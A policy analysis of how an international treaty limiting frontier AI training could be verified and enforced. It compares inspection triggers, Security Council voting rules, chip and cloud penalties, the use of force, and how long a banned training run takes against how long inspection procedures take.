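A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore have to rely mainly on human inspectors, cameras, sales records, interviews and intelligence. These are adequate for finding and counting chips. If they could not show that chips were doing permitted work, the MIRI draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors verify that they stayed off. This solves the technical problem but has a serious drawback, because it would also stop lawful work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, also describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for research that both countries can trust.

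### Who would inspect

Two teams at a research event organised by Uppsala University in April 2026 looked for patterns in past treaties. One team's paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, 95 percent of the provisions have the parties inspect each other. In treaties with more members, 47.4 percent assign inspection to an international organisation. Organisations also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other.

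Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same data but counted 31 agreements. They found that organisations are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge-inspection provisions, but only 21 percent of provisions overall. Negotiators have evidently preferred to have a neutral body handle accusations. But these figures describe what treaties allow, so an unused provision counts as much as one in daily use.

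Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation for AI but expect it to have trouble hiring. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits how long inspectors may serve. An AI inspectorate could employ ordinary technicians to count chips and check seals, but it would need specialists to judge training code. Borrowing them from governments, as UNSCOM did, would invite accusations of spying.

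The rules would also become outdated quickly. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the 1997 chemical inspection procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Inspectors would have to revise their methods continually, and each revision could restart the dispute over access.

### Three ways to start an inspection

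Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft instead requires a majority of its 15-member council to approve each visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in monitoring data would start an inspection without any government making an accusation. The table compares how each method would deal with the likely reasons nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection.

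| Reason for not asking | Goes ahead unless blocked | Council majority | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of finding nothing | Accuser takes the blame | Council shares the blame | No accuser, but false alarms weaken trust |
| Exposure of sources | Accuser must supply supporting information | Council may want more evidence before it approves | No informant needed |
| Retaliation | Accused can request an inspection in return | Accused needs a majority to retaliate | Little reason to retaliate |
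| Powerful friends | Can block penalties but rarely the visit | Can block the visit | Can weaken the trigger in advance |

The MIRI draft has one clear advantage over the chemical convention, which is that the council can act on analysis from the treaty organisation's own staff, so no government has to make the accusation itself. But winning a majority could be difficult. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats, without a veto, and the clause does not stop an accused state from voting on its own inspection. Approval needs eight votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under such a rule, the IAEA Board's 2011 vote to report Syria would have failed by one vote.

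The main version of Scher and colleagues' proposal would begin with a council of only the United States and China. If the council decided by majority vote, either country could block any inspection of itself.

The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, unless a majority of the council changes the number. That is more than the three or seven that the superpowers discussed in 1963, and the cap limits how much a rival could use inspections to harass a country. But 20 would be far too few to search for small clusters, since there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts worldwide. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit must approve the inspectors. Either could delay an inspection by withholding approval, unless they had agreed on a list of inspectors beforehand, as the draft intends.

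Automatic triggers would start an inspection without anyone having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would base the triggers on data from power grids, chip exports, cloud services and voluntary reports by operators. They favour triggers because they think challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful protector. Triggers would also ease the fear of making a false accusation.

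However, false alarms could soon discredit the system. If it covered 1,000 data centres and each produced one false alarm in ten years, inspectors would make about 100 unnecessary visits a year. Governments would also argue over the alarm settings, and a state could dispute whether an anomaly had occurred, as Security Council members disputed whether the United States had triggered snapback in 2020. An undeclared warehouse with its own generators might never trigger an alarm.

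Automatic triggers are therefore better suited to declared sites, where inspectors visit regularly and one more visit is not an accusation. For hidden sites, somebody has to decide to act on intelligence. A treaty could combine the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule with the MIRI draft's provision for staff to begin a case. Governments could then avoid making the accusation themselves, and a suspect's allies would need the votes of three quarters of the council to stop the visit. A major power could still refuse to open the site, and the inspectors could only report the refusal.

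## Penalties and voting rules for an AI treaty

Even if inspectors proved that a state had trained a banned model, the other members of an AI treaty would still have to agree on a penalty. If the treaty copied the IAEA's procedure, the United States or China could veto any Security Council penalty against itself or a friend. Drafters could change the voting rule, or agree on a penalty in advance so that nobody has to vote for it later. The Security Council did both in its snapback rule for Iran.

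### Two votes under four rules

Two votes on Iran roughly show how much the voting rule matters. On 19 September 2025, four Security Council members voted to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the restored sanctions, while China and Russia voted against and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

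The table treats the 2025 vote as a vote to impose sanctions, so the nine members that opposed relief count as votes for sanctions and the four that supported relief count as votes against. A simple majority here means eight of the fifteen members.

| Rule | 2025: sanctions on Iran (9 for, 4 against, 2 abstaining) | 2026: expert panel (11 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote with veto | Fails: China and Russia veto | Fails: China and Russia veto (the real result) |
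| Nine of fifteen, no veto | Passes with no votes to spare | Passes |
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes |
| Automatic unless a majority stops it | Takes effect: 4 votes to stop it, 8 needed | Takes effect: 2 votes to stop it, 8 needed |

Both measures fail if members have a veto and pass under every other voting rule. In reality, the sanctions did return in 2025, because the snapback procedure had already removed the veto that Iran's supporters could have used to block them. The expert panel had no similar protection from a veto.

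The automatic rule in the last row is milder than snapback, which let the United States, Britain or France insist on sanctions even if everyone else objected. Under the automatic rule, any eight members could stop the penalty. The United States and China might find the automatic rule easier to accept, since neither could punish the other over the objections of most members.

The three rules without a veto would have given different results if one or two members had abstained. Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia all voted against sanctions relief in 2025 while calling for diplomacy, and Somalia abstained on the expert panel a year later. Imposing sanctions is a bigger step than refusing to extend relief, so some of the three might have abstained on a vote to impose them. One abstention would have left eight votes for sanctions, enough for a simple majority but not for the nine-vote rule. With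 two abstentions, only the automatic penalty would have survived, because it takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. Abstaining therefore helps the accuser under an automatic penalty, but it helps the accused when a penalty needs votes to start.

Members also know the rule when they vote. Russia and China had urged Washington not to hold the 2026 vote, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026), so other members could expect a veto and support the draft with little risk. Without a veto, their votes would have decided the outcome, and both sides would have lobbied them harder. A vote to penalise the United States or China would put members under even more pressure, because most countries trade heavily with both.

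A different voting result would not have made the losing states comply. Russia and China voted in 2015 for the snapback rule on UN sanctions against Iran, but they still reject the sanctions it restored and have kept the sanctions committee from working.

A voting rule can create a legal duty and make it easier for willing governments to act. But if the United States or China were outvoted, it could still let its own companies buy chips. A penalty would work only if the states in the majority controlled something the offender needed.

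### What a snapback for AI would need

Snapback depended on sanctions that the Security Council had written years earlier and then lifted. Resolution 2231 gave certain states the right to bring them back, and the EU and Britain were ready to apply them. An AI treaty would begin with no agreed penalty to suspend and later restore. Its negotiators would have to write one, with each side knowing it might become the target.

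Penalties could start with the export restrictions that the United States and China already place on each other. Washington has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Beijing tightened its controls on rare-earth metals in 2025. A treaty could lift parts of both and restore them after a breach. The two governments did something similar in November 2025, when each suspended some of its newest export restrictions for a year. But that trade truce did not involve inspectors or depend on whether either side kept to limits on AI.

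The treaty would also have to say who can trigger the penalty and when a state loses that right. Otherwise it would invite a dispute like the one in 2020, when the United States tried to use the snapback rule of a deal it had left. In a treaty between equals, each side would want a suspended penalty to use against the other and protection from false accusations. Drafters could require inspectors to report a specific fact, such as undeclared chips or a refusal to open a site, before either side could act.

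### Chips, machines and cloud services

New AI chips are the most obvious thing to withhold. Under the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the treaty organisation would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. A state that left would therefore lose its supply without the members having to vote. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines. Before approving a sale, even to a member, the organisation would assess the risk of the buyer diverting the machines or leaving the treaty.

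Suppliers could withhold one shipment of chips for a small breach and all shipments for a large one, whereas Britain, France and Germany could only restore all the sanctions on Iran at once. A few companies also control most of the supply. Nvidia and other American firms design most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. But withholding chips would affect only future deliveries, so a state could stockpile them while it complied and then use them to break the training limit.

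Withholding chips also costs the supplier money. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. Restrictions also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic makers such as Huawei, so using the penalty once could make it less effective the next time.

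Taiwan's role creates a further problem, because Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement might work for inspecting chip factories, but asking Taiwan to cut off China as a punishment would be far more provocative.

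Another option is to stop servicing chip-making machines, which need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and American and Japanese firms make much of the other equipment. After the American export controls of October 2022, several American suppliers withdrew staff from Chinese factories. Without servicing, a factory's output would fall gradually, but the chips it had already made would keep working. China provided roughly a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost. The Dutch could in principle also refuse to service machines in the United States, but they depend on Washington for their defence, and ASML has a plant in California that makes light sources for its machines.

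Cloud companies could withdraw access to rented computing power faster than anyone could shut down a factory. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court. Each case like this gives foreign customers a reason to look for a local provider, so the cloud companies lose trust as well as revenue. The threat of losing access would be serious for a country that rents most of its computing power, but it would have little effect on the United States or China, which have large data centres of their own.

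The United States and its allies control most of these supplies, so China would be accepting penalties that the United States would rarely have to fear. China's best equivalent is to restrict rare earths, but this would not switch off any American chips either. The two countries could probably hold smaller states to a treaty by withholding chips and cloud services, if both took part. If only one did, the other could take over its customers.

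### Penalties built into the chips

Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods in their notes on withdrawal but leave them out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in large clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. Chip makers could build in locks that need continuing approval from several countries, and if a state left the treaty, the others could stop approving its chips. Governments could also move important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy them.

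The locks are the closest of these to snapback, because the penalty takes effect when other states do nothing. They would also be stronger in one respect, because a lock would stop chips that the offender already had, while the sanctions on Iran had to be applied by banks, customs officers and foreign governments. But existing chips have no such locks, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the chips' security features would withstand a determined state.

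Governments may be unwilling to buy chips that a rival can switch off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips did not and should not have kill switches. Beijing would worry even more about a switch that Washington openly controlled, since Washington might use it in a crisis over Taiwan. If each side had a switch, fear of retaliation might restrain both, but a false alarm could then shut down lawful computing in both countries.

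### The MIRI draft's council and penalties

MIRI has published two versions of its draft that treat the veto in opposite ways. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council in which no member has a veto. The council would consist of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members elected by region for two-year terms. A majority could find a violation and choose a penalty, so the United States or China could lose a vote on its own conduct.

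The website version does not specify whether the council can impose penalties with a majority of all fifteen members, which is eight, or only a majority of those present. The quorum is ten, so under the second rule six members could penalise a great power. The countries most likely to object would also be the ones whose cooperation the treaty needs most.

The treaty proposed in Scher and colleagues' report would have a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Both would have to agree to a decision, so each could block a finding against itself. They argue that no AI agreement is viable without both countries, and that a small council can change the rules faster. The arrangement reflects how power is distributed, but the council could not collectively penalize either of the two states best able to break the limits without that state's consent. Other treaty members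 would face penalties chosen by a council on which they had no vote.

Both versions have the same graded penalties. The council could require more monitoring, restrict an offender's AI work or order it to give up hardware. It could also "call for" sanctions or "recommend" what the draft calls Protective Actions, which go as far as military strikes. These last two measures would only be advice to other members, so nothing in the penalty clause would oblige them to stop trading with an offender that kept its chips. Milder steps should normally come before force, and one of them is an appeal to the Security Council, where the veto would apply again.

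Drafters could strengthen this graded scale by making some penalties automatic. If a state refused to admit inspectors, for example, suppliers could stop shipping chips to it at once, and the council would vote only on whether to resume deliveries.

### Force as a written penalty

Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and strikes on data centres. Any member could take them without the council's permission if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker would have to state publicly its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or use the clause as a pretext for changing a government. The council would review the action, and members would promise not to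 retaliate against any action that followed these rules.

The clause would also apply to non-members and to states that left. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues want to avoid another withdrawal like North Korea's from the NPT.

They acknowledge that other agreements often leave such threats unstated, but argue that a written threat deters better because it makes the consequences of a violation clearer, and that a clause about force can also limit its use. They also want force available because some leaders might wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them, and so would not be held back by fear of it.

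The threat would be believable against a country without nuclear weapons if the United States and China both supported it. It would be much less believable if one of them made it against the other, since both have nuclear weapons.

The legal basis is also weak. The draft extends the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter to pre-emptive action against AI development, but a training run is even further from an armed attack than an unfinished nuclear weapon is. A treaty cannot authorise force that the Charter forbids, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other agreements.

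Supporters could reply that members would have consented to such attacks in advance. The African Union's founding treaty has a comparable clause, which lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's members must decide together, whereas the MIRI draft would let one state decide alone, and the Union has never used force under its clause. A target state might also have withdrawn its consent before the attack, and non-members would never have consented.

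The website version would make force easier to justify by defining unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. Under this definition, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could support a claim to use force, even though it is smaller than the run that produced DeepSeek-V3. The attacker would still have to show that its response was proportionate.

The greatest danger is that a limited strike could start a war. Once people had died, the attacked government would find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate, and it might not know whether more strikes were coming. Large data centres also run services for banks, hospitals and armed forces, so a strike could harm much more than AI training. Since the attacker would judge the evidence first, it could use the clause as an excuse to cripple a rival's computing industry. If the council's only members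 were the United States and China, the attacker could block any ruling against itself.

Strikes might also fail to remove the threat, since a finished AI model would be even easier to protect from bombing than Iran's enriched uranium was.

Scher and colleagues respond that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. This is a good reason to keep the draft's limits on force, but not to let one state act on its own evidence or to promise that nobody will retaliate. Drafters could keep the limits and remove those two provisions.

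### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

More modest proposals take the IAEA as their model. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits, test whether developers followed safety standards and restrict how they used their systems. Wasil (2024) writes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that such proposals usually also aim to share the benefits of AI widely, and that some would have the agency monitor advanced chips as the IAEA monitors uranium. He relates them to a separate idea for a joint international laboratory, which alone could work on AI at or beyond human level. Other countries would need inspectors to look for rival projects elsewhere.

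Wasil, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, notes that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, so it depends on the Security Council and powerful governments. Those governments can protect an ally or abandon an agreement, as the United States did with the Iran deal. He adds that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after seeing them used in 1945, while experts still disagree about whether and when AI will become comparably dangerous.

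Wasil does not reject the model, because he thinks independent inspections give governments valuable information. He expects compliance to rise and fall, and argues that an agreement only has to last long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely. He suggests a joint laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do this. His tolerance for uneven compliance suits an agency that enforces ordinary safety standards much better than it suits MIRI's ban, because MIRI believes one successful violation could be fatal.

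The IAEA's early history is another warning for an AI agency. Its founders expected it to store nuclear material and supply it to members, which would have given force to its power to ask for the material back. But countries mostly bought reactors and fuel directly from other governments and their companies, so the agency had little to withhold. An AI agency would also have little to withhold if chip makers could sell without its approval. The MIRI draft avoids this by requiring the agency's approval for every sale.

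Other proposals leave the penalties to national governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies whether each country regulates AI to an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. *Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and restrict exports to countries outside the group. Neither plan needs the Security Council to approve a penalty. A group of chip-supplying countries could put strong pressure on a small country this way, but penalising the United States would require the US government to cut off its own companies.

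## How fast each procedure runs compared with a training run

A treaty council can penalise a banned training run only after someone has noticed it and the council has agreed on what happened. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could finish in days or weeks. The first UN sanctions on Iran came more than four years after an exile group exposed the country's secret enrichment plant.

### Deadlines and decisions

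Most of the delay in past cases came from governments deciding what to do, though some came from waiting periods in the rules.

| Procedure | Time fixed in the rules | Time governments took |
|---|---|---|
| Referral of Iran, 2002–2006 | One month, in the Security Council's first demand | 42 months from exposure to referral, then over 10 months to the first sanctions |
| Snapback, 2019–2025 | 30 days, or 65 with the deal's own dispute stages | Six years from the first breaches to the notification |
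| Chemical challenge inspection | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours to entry | No request since 1997 |
| Inspections in Iraq from 1991 | None | Four days' detention with documents in 1991; about three weeks outside the agriculture ministry in 1992 |
| MIRI draft (not in force) | 5 days to answer a complaint; 24 hours to open a site | No deadline for the council's decision |

The IAEA Statute gives a state a "reasonable time" to correct a breach but does not say how long that is. After the Natanz plant was exposed in August 2002, the IAEA Board took 37 months to find Iran in non-compliance and four more to report it to the Security Council, which then took six months to make a demand and another five to impose sanctions. The delay was of some use, because Iran paused enrichment for part of it.

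The chemical rules allow much faster access to sites a state has already declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host must bring inspectors to the boundary of a declared facility within 24 hours of their arrival. For most of these facilities, the pre-entry briefing can last no more than three hours. With the minimum notice, inspectors could enter 39 hours after the state learns the location, compared with 120 hours at an undeclared site.

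The MIRI draft gives a state five days to answer questions about its compliance, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues say that even five may be too long. They hope their deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before using force. But the council in their draft could still spend months debating whether to approve an inspection, because the 24-hour deadline starts only after approval.

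### How long a run takes

The length of a training run is

t = C / (N × P × u)

where C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips and P is the top speed of each chip. The last term, u, is utilisation, the share of that top speed that the run achieves. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 of them would reach the ban threshold in

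10²⁴ / (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Ten thousand chips would need about three days.

| H100 chips | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 390 days | 292 days | 234 days |
| 1,000 | 39 days | 29 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 3.9 days | 2.9 days | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 9.4 hours | 7.0 hours | 5.6 hours |

Doubling either the number of chips or the utilisation halves the time. The number of chips matters more in practice, because it can vary a thousandfold, while utilisation in large runs is usually between 30 and 50 percent. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model. The time in the bottom row is optimistic, because engineers would struggle to divide such a small run efficiently among 100,000 chips. Using 8-bit arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assume, would halve all these times.

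The time inspectors have also depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. MIRI's limit is the lowest, another is 10²⁵ FLOP, and two are 10²⁷. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for 292 days, so inspectors would have far longer to find it, but a limit that high would also allow much more capable models. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, which leaves inspectors the least time. A thousand chips would reach it in three days, and 10,000 in seven hours.

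### Which procedures could act in time

Suppose a state starts a training run of about 70 hours on 10,000 chips when it learns that inspectors are coming. Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors could enter a declared site 31 hours before the run ended, but they might not reach an undeclared one until 50 hours after it ended. Under the MIRI draft, they could enter either site with almost two days left, if the council had already approved the visit. These are best cases, because a hidden run would probably have started before anyone suspected it.

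With 1,000 chips, inspectors would have more than three weeks to catch the run in progress, but a formal finding would still be unlikely before it ended. If the state and the inspectors used all the time the chemical rules allow, the state would receive the draft report after about 28 days, and the run would finish on day 29.

Entering a site also does not stop the computation. The MIRI draft requires a government to halt any banned run it discovers in its territory, but if that government ordered the run, inspectors could only report what they saw. Snapback takes 30 days, and any cluster of more than about 970 chips could finish a banned run in that time. A referral like Iran's would come far too late for almost any run.

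Daley argues that a system which detects a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". He wants data centres to produce evidence of compliance during training. He also wants governments to agree in advance on a fast way to challenge a suspected violator and on graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

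### Why a finished model is hard to undo

In Iraq, inspectors arrived years after the country had produced most of its weapons, yet they could still destroy chemical agents and account for almost all of the long-range missiles. They could account for the missiles because moving one reduced the count at its original site. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the copy. Inspectors could watch an operator erase every drive in a data centre without knowing whether someone had sent a copy abroad the day before. Records of who had opened the files and what had left the building would help, but only if monitoring had started before the copying.

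The closest nuclear parallel is Iran's unverified stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran cannot copy its uranium and would still have to build a weapon, whereas a model's weights, the numbers set during training, are ready to use and can be copied any number of times.

A copied model needs chips to run, so hardware controls would still limit what a violator could do with it, but they would not prevent small-scale use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A copy of a model that size could therefore run on hardware that nobody has to declare. Scher and colleagues say that if a model were dangerous merely to run, a treaty would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive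 checks.

Late penalties could still discourage other states from violating the treaty and make a larger second training run harder. But Iklé regarded restoring the situation that existed before the breach as the minimum response to a violation, and late penalties could not do that.

### Warning before the run starts

The strongest reason for optimism is that preparing for a run takes much longer than the run. A state that wanted a new hidden cluster would need chips, a building, power and cooling. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. This was exceptionally fast, and xAI had started with an empty factory building. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster could in theory complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, but outsiders would have had about four months to notice its construction.

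Monitoring chip production could provide even earlier warning. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processors. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would mainly have to search for chips hidden before the treaty began.

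None of this helps if the cluster already exists. A government could expel inspectors from a declared data centre and start a banned run the same day. Other governments would know at once that something was wrong, but at a site with 10,000 chips they would have about three days to act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place could make such a breakout too quick to stop. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, they might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft leaves chips in place despite the risk so that people can keep using existing AI.

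The draft also requires states to gather their chips into fewer sites, which would be easier to watch and disable but could finish a run sooner. Inspectors could offset this by limiting the speed of the links between chips, which the draft allows.

One banned run would not necessarily decide a race between two countries, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a victim of cheating would have to respond. Two countries agree to pause, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader can stay ahead only if

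D + ℓ < T

where D is the time it takes to detect the cheating, ℓ is the time it takes to respond, and T is the time the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's example T is 12 months at the start of the pause. It is longer than the original lead because the follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so T falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If detection takes ten months, the leader can respond in time at the beginning of the pause but not a year later.

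By this measure, a chemical-style inspection and a 30-day snapback would both be fast enough if detection was quick and governments did not hesitate. The 15 months between the Board's finding against Iran and the first sanctions would be too long even at the start.

Gan also finds that monitoring can deter cheating without catching most of it. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection within the 12 months is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That success rate would be too high for MIRI's ban. Gan's numbers are illustrative and depend on assumed benefits for each country, and the model's response to detected cheating is to resume the race.

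### Pausing a run before a finding

Officials could gain time by stopping a suspicious run before anyone proves a violation. The Security Council took a provisional measure of this kind in July 2006, when it demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. But the demand needed the same votes as any other resolution and came almost four years after the exposure of Natanz.

The MIRI draft would let technical staff pause a declared training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also immediately lower the training limits for 30 days. In the main version, these decisions would take effect without a vote, but either the United States or China could then veto them.

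The two versions of the draft also differ on what happens when officials do not respond to a request to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the request is approved after 30 days without a response, although staff can extend the period. In the main version, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve the run in writing before it starts. Requiring both approvals is safer, but either country could hold up its rival's lawful research by refusing to sign.

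A pause order would not stop a hidden run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes building the limits into the hardware, so that chips stop after a set amount of computation or when their licence expires. Clusters above a certain size could also shut down automatically. The paper compares this to deducting tax from wages instead of collecting it later. It would be the fastest form of enforcement, but the paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready.

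Any system that acts on suspicion will stop some harmless runs. Suppose officials monitor 1,000 declared runs a year, ten of them dangerous, and their tests flag nine of those ten and 5 percent of the rest. They would pause nine dangerous runs and about 50 harmless ones. Each mistaken pause would cost money, though less than most penalties would. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could resume from the latest one. If chips rent for $2 an hour, 10,000 idle chips would cost about $480,000 a day.

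Repeated mistakes would do more political damage, especially if most of them affected one country. The draft makes this worse by letting a pause last until staff consider the run safe. If a pause expired after a week unless the council renewed it, it would be harder to abuse, and inspectors would still have time to reach the site and test the saved copies.
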